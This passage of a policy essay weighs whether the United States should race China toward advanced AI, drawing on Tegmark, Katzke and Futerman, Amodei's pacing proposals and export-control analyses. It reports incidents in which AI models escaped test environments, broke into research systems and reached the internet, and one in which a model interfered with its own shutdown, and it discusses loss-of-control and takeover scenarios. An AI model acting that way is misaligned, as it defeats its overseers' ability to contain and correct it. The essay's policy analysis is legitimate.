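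Chinese leaders who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to sabotage American AI projects. Persuading Beijing of the danger could therefore make it harder for the United States to finish the race, and China might be no more willing to slow down.

### Whether China is racing toward general AI

All of this assumes that China is in the race Americans have in mind, the one to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, disputed this in The Wire China in the second half of 2025. They accepted that China was competing hard in AI, but argued that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

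They gave several reasons. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close or that current methods could reach it. The country's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and nothing resembling a Manhattan Project had appeared. The government was focusing on spreading AI through the economy to help China move away from low-cost exports. A law that promised private companies stronger rights also suggested that the state was loosening its control, which would be unusual if it were preparing a centralised crash programme.

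Official policy in 2026 still fits this description. Chen's essay calls for an "application-oriented approach". Cowhig describes the AI Plus initiative, the government's main AI plan, as a strategy for spreading the technology across six fields, including factories, scientific research, elderly care and city management. Building a general intelligence is not one of the six.

But Chinese companies can race without a national project, as American ones do. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot both want to build AGI. Moonshot's best model is about three months behind the American frontier, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself. These companies are trying to build the same kind of general-purpose system as their American rivals, whatever planners in Beijing would like them to do with it.

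The *Qiushi* essay's warning about an intelligence explosion also weakens the claim that Chinese officials don't take such systems seriously, though it falls far short of an order to build them. The evidence from 2026 as a whole suggests that the government is mainly pursuing applications, while companies pursue general AI with its permission.

It is hard to tell how much of China's focus on applications is a choice. A country with a sixth of its rival's computing power would be sensible to concentrate on applications even if it wanted AGI, since it could expect to lose a race to build it. The government's emphasis might change if Chinese chip production improved quickly. The argument in The Wire China is therefore better evidence about what Beijing is doing than about what it would do with more chips.

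If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are broadly right, slowing down would harm the United States less than advocates of racing suppose. China would keep going, but it would take longer to reach the systems that Americans fear most. Chinese companies that learn from American models' answers would also have less to learn if those models improved more slowly.

Frightening China about AI could also push it to race. A leadership that doubts AGI is coming has no reason to race for it. Noah Smith wanted to make China "properly scared", but the argument that would scare it is that AI may soon be powerful enough to end human control of the world. Leaders who accepted that argument would also see that they might gain enormously from building such AI. Some would respond by seeking an agreement, and others by starting the national project that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could not find.

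### Inferring fear from conduct

Racing is therefore poor evidence of indifference. Suppose someone thinks Beijing is equally likely to be frightened or indifferent, and that a frightened government would race 80% of the time and an indifferent one 95%. These numbers are invented, but if anything they overstate how much fear restrains governments that distrust each other. If China then races, that person should raise the probability of indifference only from 50% to 54%.

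The United States is the clearest example of a country that fears AI and races anyway. Amodei's company is still building more capable models despite his warnings. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. The head of a Chinese AI company who shared his fears would presumably have the same worry about the United States.

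*Global Times* inferred from Anthropic's spending that the company's fear was insincere. Americans who infer from Chinese models that Beijing doesn't care about AI risk are reasoning the same way. If Amodei is sincere, that inference is unreliable, and it might be just as unreliable about Xi. Still, Trump's dismissal of the warnings is a reminder that a leader may really be indifferent.

An advocate of racing can grant that Xi fears catastrophe and still argue that China will not slow down, because it distrusts Washington, fears dependence and expects to keep control. Those reasons alone are enough to support premise 4. Critics of racing can quote the *Qiushi* essay to answer anyone who calls the Chinese leadership oblivious, but they still need to show that its fear would lead it to hold back.

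Fear does affect how long premise 4 is likely to stay true, since a frightened and distrustful government races partly because it expects America to. Actions that require some sacrifice would help distinguish such a government from an indifferent one. Even while racing, a frightened government should be willing to fund safety research, prepare ways to shut systems down, and accept inspections that bind both sides equally.

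## If the greatest danger comes from American systems

American companies have the most capable AI, so the first system able to cause a catastrophe will probably be American. A Chinese leader who feared catastrophe would therefore have good reason to fear American AI most, and Americans have the same reason.

People can mean two things when they say the greatest danger comes from American systems. On the equal-risk view, controlling very capable AI is an unsolved technical problem, and any country that built such a system would run about the same risk. On the leader-first view, the danger arrives at a certain level of capability, which the United States will reach first because it is ahead. On either view, it matters much less whether Chinese developers are careless. Carelessness makes little difference to the risk on the first view, and on the second, the danger arrives before a comparable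 Chinese system exists.

### Warnings and pauses in 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, drew more than 150 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He called the risk from existing models "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported, but he worries about later systems that can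 improve themselves.

Others in the field gave odds of 10%, 20% or sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, but he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

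These are personal judgements that outsiders can't check. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them, though this doesn't explain well why someone would resign. Hubinger's figure also covers AI in general. It doesn't separate American from Chinese systems or show how much risk racing would add, so it isn't comparable with the threshold of about one third in the worked calculation.

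The incidents of 2026 are firmer evidence, though of something far short of extinction. The most serious was the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei cited in September. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got out of an internal test and broke into parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

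A month later, a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe, had assumed the model could not get online, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

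No one died in these incidents, and an escaped model that breaks into a few companies is far less dangerous than one that nobody can stop. But the incidents happened during training and testing inside the laboratory, so rules about which models a company may release would not have prevented them. They also showed that a leading company could be wrong about whether its controls worked.

The evidence fits both views of where the danger lies. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Similar failures at three companies suggest a shared technical problem more than carelessness at one firm. The DeepSeek model interfered with its own shutdown in Concordia AI's test, which suggests that Chinese developers have the problem too.

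Whoever leads the race may also face the danger first. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with a Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. DW reported that one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was more capable than the newest model OpenAI had released. Chinese companies were probably months away from having to contain anything similar.

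### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark had used the equal-risk view against the entente strategy two years earlier. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark 2024) argued that the contest to build AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one builds it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser.

His main reason was that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wrote that most alignment work on language models trained them not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, programming tools and other software, and thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun.

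Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a good plan would have no reason to hide it, because it would rather have a competitor control AGI than have no one control it. Several readers responded with plans. One proposed training a model on large sets of examples of human values before it becomes capable enough to deceive its trainers. Tegmark replied that this plan lacked proofs and the numerical limits on risk that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Hubinger's remark suggests that no one has met Tegmark's challenge yet.

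Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards. They would hold back AGI until its developers could convincingly quantify the risk, as makers of nuclear reactors must show that the chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. The industry is far from meeting this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treated safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation.

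Some readers who agreed with Tegmark about the race were unconvinced by tool AI. It is easy to show that people can control a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins. But customers want a general assistant, and whether people can control one is still in dispute. Calling the permitted kind "controllable" does not settle that. Another reader expected the cost of building AGI to fall until a small private data centre, and later a home computer, would be enough. Governments would then need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce a ban.

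"Suicide race" is also too strong a term unless catastrophe is close to certain. Suppose every builder runs the same risk, r. Using the values from the worked calculation, an American lead is then worth 1 − r and a Chinese lead (1 − r)v, so the advantage of an American lead is:

(1 − r)(1 − v)

If v is 0.2, this advantage is 0.72 when r is 10% and 0.08 when r is 90%. A high risk makes winning worth much less, but winning is still better than losing unless catastrophe is certain.

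A smaller prize justifies less extra danger, though. Suppose again that racing raises the chance of an American lead from 60% to 90%. If the common risk is 10%, racing is worse only if it makes American systems more than 24 percentage points riskier. If the common risk is 90%, an extra 2.7 points is enough. Tegmark could therefore be right about hurrying even if he exaggerates in describing the race.

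### "The Manhattan Trap"

Tegmark's argument depends on how likely loss of control is. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use what advocates of racing already believe to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, without taking a position on that likelihood.

Katzke and Futerman attribute two assumptions to the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require the technology to overcome nuclear deterrence and to improve military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with or interrupt a gradual improvement. The second is that states understand this advantage, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

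If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and hope that the fighting stayed limited. If Chinese spies could steal the technology, China would have less reason to attack, but America would lose its lead.

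Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons Beijing might not attack. It might not have grasped what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. Washington might keep the project secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. Or Beijing might expect to win, but this would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

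**Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces would be extremely dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control. The assumed sudden leap in capability would also make escape more likely, because methods that controlled one system might fail on a far more capable successor, and there would be very little time to develop new ones. A race would draw people and computers away from that work.

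Whoever controlled such a system could dominate the United States as well as its enemies. A few officials or executives would have the means to stage a coup, and a race would require them to work quickly and in secret.

The argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who accepts nearly all of these assumptions. It is much weaker against someone like Bessent, who wants America to stay ahead but need not believe that a single invention will decide the contest. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general lead in technology. If AI improves gradually, the trap is less dangerous, but there is also less reason to rush.

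Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, like the first game in the previous section. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. If p is again the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. In the earlier game, p had to be above two-thirds. The threshold is lower here because Katzke and Futerman value avoiding a race so highly, which is also why they think imperfect inspections would be enough.

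They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from commercial AI, and therefore easier to check. That looks doubtful now, because the models OpenAI paused in August were ones it meant to sell, and the same training runs improve its products and bring it closer to superintelligence.

### When states and citizens want different things

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. A state that cares only about its own survival considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

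American citizens might choose differently, because most of them could survive the end of American independence but not human extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control if it built the system. The chances are then:

| | Extinction through loss of control | Chinese domination | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States builds | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| United States holds back | 2% | 18% | 80% |

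If extinction counts as a harm of 1 and Chinese domination as a harm of d, the expected harm is 0.10 from building and 0.02 + 0.18d from holding back. Building is therefore better only if d is above about 0.44. A citizen who thought domination a third as bad as extinction would want the government to hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this position during the Manhattan Project, when some people feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

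This gap between states and citizens also weakens the claim that both countries face a trust dilemma, because the choice to race depends on the payoffs of the people who make it. A ruler who expected to command the winning system might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That ruler would race even if every citizen of both countries preferred restraint. The same could be true of a company whose founders and investors would gain most of the profit from winning while everyone shared the risk.

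*The Manhattan Trap* shows that a race is a bad choice for two states that understand the danger and represent their people, but it doesn't show that actual leaders will see it that way.

### A risk well short of certainty

Advocates of racing can accept much of this and still think the risk worth taking. Hubinger's figure implies that humanity could have close to a 90% chance of surviving the next decade of AI, and AI might cure diseases and make almost everyone richer. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* argued that if the United States was highly confident that China would race regardless, racing could be its best strategy even if an AI takeover was likely. There would still be some chance that AI stayed under control, and in that case it would matter who controlled it.

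The reasoning is valid, and it shows that a serious risk of extinction doesn't settle the question by itself. Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing way to control it would be "crazy" even for someone who feared permanent tyranny much more than extinction. That is true if control is very unlikely, but if the risk is 10%, it depends on how bad and how likely the tyranny is.

But advocates of racing still have to justify the extra risk from hurrying, since a careful pace would keep most of the benefits of AI. Someone can think AI is well worth a 10% risk and still refuse to raise that risk to 30% to get it a year earlier. Tegmark adds that controllable tools could deliver most of the benefits people want from AI. If he is even partly right, slowing down would sacrifice less than it seems.

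### If China would build it anyway

Another reply is that stopping would only change who builds the dangerous system. Anthropic made much of this argument in a June report on self-improving AI. It wrote that a meaningful pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

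In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) quotes these passages and points out that the report never mentions China. He doubts that Beijing would join a pause, and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American advantage.

This again relies on premise 2, that China can and will build advanced AI, and premise 4, that it would not slow down if the United States did. Neither premise requires Beijing to be indifferent to catastrophe. Beijing as Goldstein describes it could fear catastrophe and still hope to gain from an American pause.

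The reply is weaker if an American stop would also slow China down, as it probably would if Chinese companies had fewer American models to learn from. On the leader-first view, such a stop would postpone the danger, though perhaps only by months.

It also matters whether two dangerous projects are worse than one. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If both countries build, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36%, and America could cut it to 20% by stopping, even if China never slowed down. But if both projects have the same hidden flaw, they will fail or succeed together, and the chance is 20% whether or not America stops. The same is true if a safe American system could protect the world from a later Chinese one. The equal-risk view makes a shared flaw more plausible, which helps the advocates of racing on this point.

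Tegmark gave a different answer when readers asked him about China. He said he had yet to hear a version of "but China!" that made sense if the race was suicidal, and that people who used this argument usually dismissed the risk of extinction too. In his view, neither country needs a treaty to hold back, because the US government has no interest in letting an American company build something that would overthrow it, nor does the Chinese Communist Party with a Chinese company. Each would therefore forbid uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, and they could then work together to stop everyone else.

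Tegmark has reason to expect Beijing to hold back only if Beijing believes it could not control AGI. Chinese official texts suggest some fear of losing control, but also a good deal of confidence that the state can develop and govern AI at once. A government with that confidence could set strict standards for consumer products while running a secret military project, as one of Tegmark's readers objected. Tegmark's case against racing therefore depends more on Chinese beliefs about catastrophic risk than Goldstein's doubts about a pause do.

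### Whether the leader is best placed to make AI safe

People at AI companies most often reply that somebody has to solve the safety problem, and the leader has the best chance. The leader has the most capable models to study, sees new kinds of dangerous behaviour first and can pay for safeguards that a struggling rival could not. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* set out a plan to build an automated AI researcher and use it to help with alignment research. If that system could do years of safety work in months, the company that had it first might make AI safer for everyone.

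This argument is partly right. OpenAI learned about gaps in its controls because its models were capable enough to find them, and theory alone would not have identified those particular gaps. But a company can learn from its most capable model without hurrying to build the next one. After both incidents, OpenAI slowed down to apply what it had learned.

Using AI to align AI is also circular, because people would have to trust the automated researcher before its work could reassure them. Anthropic warned in a June report that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls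 for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. If so, solving alignment first would not be enough to make winning safe.

One of Tegmark's readers described a related attitude that might be hard to change. Some people expect to build AGI inside a secure laboratory, study it there and decide later whether to use it. Telling them that AGI is dangerous makes them keener to get it before their enemies do. This reader thought they would change their minds only if they believed AGI could escape from the laboratory. The incidents at OpenAI are the best evidence so far that this can happen, though today's models are far less capable than the AGI they have in mind.

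A lead can help a careful company, provided it uses some of that lead for safety. A company that rushes to keep its full lead gains much less, because it keeps meeting new dangers with little time to study them.

### How much danger each conclusion can bear

If American systems are very dangerous, going as fast as possible is the hardest of the three conclusions to defend. It is defensible only if slowing down would do little to reduce the danger. The pauses of 2026 suggest that slowing down does help, at least with dangers that companies already know about, since OpenAI used the time to strengthen its monitoring and containment. An advocate of speed could reply that such repairs will do nothing against superintelligence. But if nothing done at a slower pace would help, it is hard to see why a rushed project would be safe enough to make the race worth winning.

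The case for denying China advanced chips remains much stronger, because doing so holds Chinese systems back without making American ones more dangerous. Even someone as pessimistic as Tegmark could welcome fewer companies able to build AGI. But export controls offer no protection from American systems, and they could increase the danger of war if Beijing thought Washington was close to a decisive advantage and was using them to keep it. That danger would probably be smaller if American companies were visibly pacing themselves.

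The conclusion that America should not stop alone can hold even at a high risk of catastrophe from American systems, as long as China would keep going. In the worked calculation, a careful but very bad Chinese lead was worth 0.18. If a complete American stop were certain to give China the lead, continuing at a careful pace would therefore be better than stopping unless American systems had more than an 82% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Chinese systems were also just as dangerous as American ones, continuing would be better at any risk short of certainty, provided a safe Chinese lead was worth less than a safe American one.

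That calculation counts only the danger from whichever country leads. Stopping alone becomes more attractive if two projects are more dangerous than one, or if China might realistically stop too. If the chance that China would follow were 50%, and a halt by both countries were worth 0.8, stopping would be worth 0.49. Continuing at a careful pace would then be better only if the risk from American systems was below about 30%.

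## How much time a lead can buy

Developing AI carefully takes longer than racing, and if China keeps going, the extra time shortens the American lead. Many people who fear both China and an AI catastrophe therefore argue that America should get well ahead, then use some of that lead to proceed carefully.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted America and its allies to have a "healthy lead" so that they could "cash in" parts of it when safety required. He thought they might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A six-month delay would fit easily within a two-year lead but not within a two-month one.

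Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by considering incentives. It expects a close race to discourage safety tests and regulation, and it thinks a large lead would relieve that pressure and give democracies "breathing room" to set rules.

Amodei argued, in Bauschard's summary, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. In an earlier discussion of American AI legislation with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

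Amodei also explained why extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. He thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about when to slow down. Aschenbrenner would wait until the critical moment, which requires racing to win the lead first. Amodei would slow down now and rely on export controls, rather than a race, to hold China back.

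### Evaluators and common limits

Amodei's plan has three steps, the last of which is coordination with China. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

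Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. Without evaluators, no company could be sure that a rival was keeping a promise to slow down, though evaluators don't slow anything down themselves.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This agreement is necessary because several American companies share the lead over China. Anthropic is only slightly ahead of OpenAI and Google, so if it spent three months on safety alone, an American rival would overtake it long before a Chinese one caught up.

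In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) set out what this step would require. The companies would have to agree on what to limit, which might be their models' abilities or how they divide computing power between serving customers and developing new systems. They would also need a way to check compliance. The government would then have to bind any company that refused to join and remove legal obstacles, since competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. Leicht thinks that even one major developer outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before.

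Two months later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought no one knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it. Who should decide is also an open question. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

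In November Amodei proposed putting much of this into law. His outline would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed at which AI is used to improve AI and, more generally, the pace of frontier AI development.

### The shortfall

Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. The American lead is about three months in general ability and up to seven months in cyberattack capability.

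If China keeps developing AI at its present speed, a three-month lead allows American companies three months of delay in total. They could stop for three months or work at half speed for six. Either way, they would fall three months behind their original schedule, and China would have caught up.

China might slow down too, willingly or not. Let m be the share of an American delay that China matches, so that m is 0.4 if America loses ten months and China loses four. A lead of L months then pays for a delay of:

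L/(1 − m)

The table shows how far each lead falls short of Amodei's year or two if China matches nothing, and how much China would have to match to make up the difference. The last two rows show the low and high ends of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hopes to reach through tighter controls.

| American lead | Short of one year by | Short of two years by | m needed for one year | m needed for two years |
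|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 21 months | 75% | 88% |
| 7 months | 5 months | 17 months | 42% | 71% |
| 12 months | 0 | 12 months | 0 | 50% |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures favor the plan because they assume America uses up its whole lead. It would then be level with China, which is the situation Anthropic and Aschenbrenner most want to avoid. If America kept two months in reserve, a three-month lead would allow a delay of one month. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead left no margin for safety.

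Amodei may also be asking for too little time. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. No one expects a lead that long. Lifland concludes that China will probably have to slow down as well.

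Only a wider lead or a higher m can make up the shortfall. Part of m doesn't depend on what Beijing wants. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that slower progress in American laboratories would probably also slow the development of open models elsewhere, though it calls this speculation. Chinese companies would have less to copy, and a company short of chips can't speed up much because its rival has paused.

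The same essay suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing internal development much, which would preserve the lead. Slower releases might help defenders prepare for misuse, but they would do little about loss of control inside the laboratory.

The rest of m depends on Beijing. If Chinese leaders would refuse restraint whatever Washington offered, m consists only of what is forced on Chinese companies by chip shortages and a lack of models to copy. If they fear AI risk but distrust Washington, m could be much higher under the right terms. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of the September proposal probably reflected its rivalry with Washington rather than a permanent position. He thinks its view may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

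Beijing's attitude limits how far America can slow down. But even if Beijing were indifferent to AI risk in every sense, America could still delay by a few months before China caught up. Someone who cites Chinese indifference as a reason not to slow down at all has to explain why America shouldn't take even that short delay.

### What safety costs in time

Many safety measures take very little time. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated their cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Two nonprofits that tested models for dangerous behaviour had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander assumed similar work might cost a large company $25 million, compared with perhaps $25 billion or more to train its next model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost of safety to roughly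 1% of the training cost.

He also estimated that ten times as much computing power was worth a lead of one to two years. Because log₁₀ 1.01 is about 0.0043, making training 1% more expensive would reduce that lead by 0.0043 of its length, or between two and three days. If safety rules made training 10% more expensive, ten times his estimate, the lead would shrink by two weeks to a month.

This is a good answer to politicians who say that any regulation would hand the race to China. Some safety rules may even protect the lead, since security that stops a model from getting out also makes it harder for a spy to get in. But Alexander was costing tests and disclosure, and pacing is much more expensive:

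- Monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's, which adds about a fifth to the computing power a job needs, would cost one to two months by Alexander's rule if it applied to all training.
- Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. That is nearly half of a three-month lead.
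- Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

A company could keep training models by other means during the waiting period, so a 90-day wait would set it back less than 90 days. But the wait would apply again to each new frontier model, and the setback would grow as companies came to rely more on AI for their research.

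Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei is right by industry standards, but it would take eight or nine such delays to make up a year.

### Whether export controls can widen the lead

Anthropic wants to lengthen America's lead by closing the gaps in the chip controls and stopping distillation. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten the controls, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei and Mowshowitz both think the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

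Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement would double America's advantage in computing power in 2027. Under Alexander's rule, doubling the ratio adds three and a half to seven months to the lead. America would then be roughly seven to fourteen months ahead, enough for Aschenbrenner's six-month delay and perhaps for the lower end of Amodei's range.

But that rule overstates today's lead. A sixfold advantage should already give a lead of at least nine months, while the actual lead in general ability is about three. If we scale the rule down to match today's lead of three to seven months, doubling the ratio adds only one to three months.

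Copying through distillation is one likely reason for the difference. If Chhabra is even roughly right that Anthropic might be 18 months ahead without it, stopping distillation would extend the lead more than doubling the computing advantage would. It may also be harder, because the copiers use accounts that look like ordinary customers'. Anthropic argues that the two measures reinforce each other, since a company needs a certain amount of computing power to distil a model effectively.

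Beijing could respond to tighter controls by making more of its own chips. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that controls speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant. Alexander replies that China wants to make its own chips anyway and would use American ones in the meantime. He is probably right about what China wants, but if it succeeded, the American advantage would be smaller by 2030 than it is today under Rhodium Group's projections, even with strict controls.

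Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the think tank CSIS, that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants permanent superiority. It matters less to someone who wants a year or two for safety research, because delay is their aim.

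The delay may come too late, though. Amodei expects his measures to widen the lead over three to five years, while the swarm of agents he fears could arrive within six to twelve months of September. Rhodium Group also thinks Washington will probably enforce the controls only in part, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the president's advisers disagree. If so, American companies would face the first dangerous systems with a lead close to today's.

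Pacing also removes one source of a longer lead. Anthropic hopes a computing advantage will compound, partly because AI will help build its successors and the country with more chips will pull further ahead. Amodei's speed limit is meant to restrain that process. He thinks the process is dangerous, so he could reasonably accept a smaller lead, but he can't count on a runaway lead if the law restrains the process that would produce it.

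### Whether anyone would spend it

A lead is useful for safety only if whoever holds it gives part of it up. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". Democracies use their advantage to set rules, attract allies, deter attacks and press Beijing to cooperate. The scenario doesn't describe American companies slowing down. Anthropic published it four months before Amodei called for pacing, so it may no longer reflect his plans. But it shows that a lead has many other uses, and slowing down would leave less of it for deterrence or bargaining.

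The Trump administration also treats the lead as something to keep. Bessent calls it America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that thinks so has little reason to approve a delay of six months, let alone a year. If the lead grew to two years, officials could say the policy was working and should continue.

The companies have been more willing to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays this year that lost them time against each other. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". These decisions are evidence that a leader can slow down with the lead it already has, which weakens the case for racing first.

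Anyone who promises to slow down later should therefore be able to say what would trigger the slowdown and who could enforce it, because otherwise the promise is hard to distinguish from a plan to keep racing. Amodei's proposed law is an attempt to specify both.

### What happens after the lead runs out

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks a more basic question: if America builds artificial general intelligence a year or two before China, "then what?" China would know it was possible, could borrow or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to hurry. Branwen challenges supporters of a race to say what they would do in the meantime.

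The possible answers are all difficult. America could risk war by using its AI to sabotage Chinese projects or by threatening air strikes on them. It could share the technology with Beijing and give up the advantage it had raced to gain. Or it could do nothing and have a year of very fast economic growth before the Chinese systems arrived. Branwen compares this with 1945, when the United States had the atomic bomb but no plan it was willing to carry out to stop others from getting one.

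Branwen rejects the idea of asking the AI for a way out, because people would still have to be willing to carry out whatever it proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies have no good plan either. He argues that most of their leaders don't want to let AI systems take charge of the world but have not found a better way to live with superintelligence. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it.

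Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world and offer other countries peaceful uses of the technology in return, as America did with nuclear power. This would require a lead still large enough to make other countries comply after America had given up part of it to proceed more cautiously.

People who want a lead mainly for safety argue, more modestly, that American researchers might use the extra months to learn how to keep advanced AI under control, then publish the methods before China built anything comparable. The methods would remain useful after the lead was gone, and America would not have to dominate anyone. But they would protect the world from Chinese systems only if Chinese developers chose to use them, or if safe American systems could contain the damage when they didn't.

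## Expecting China to join an agreement later

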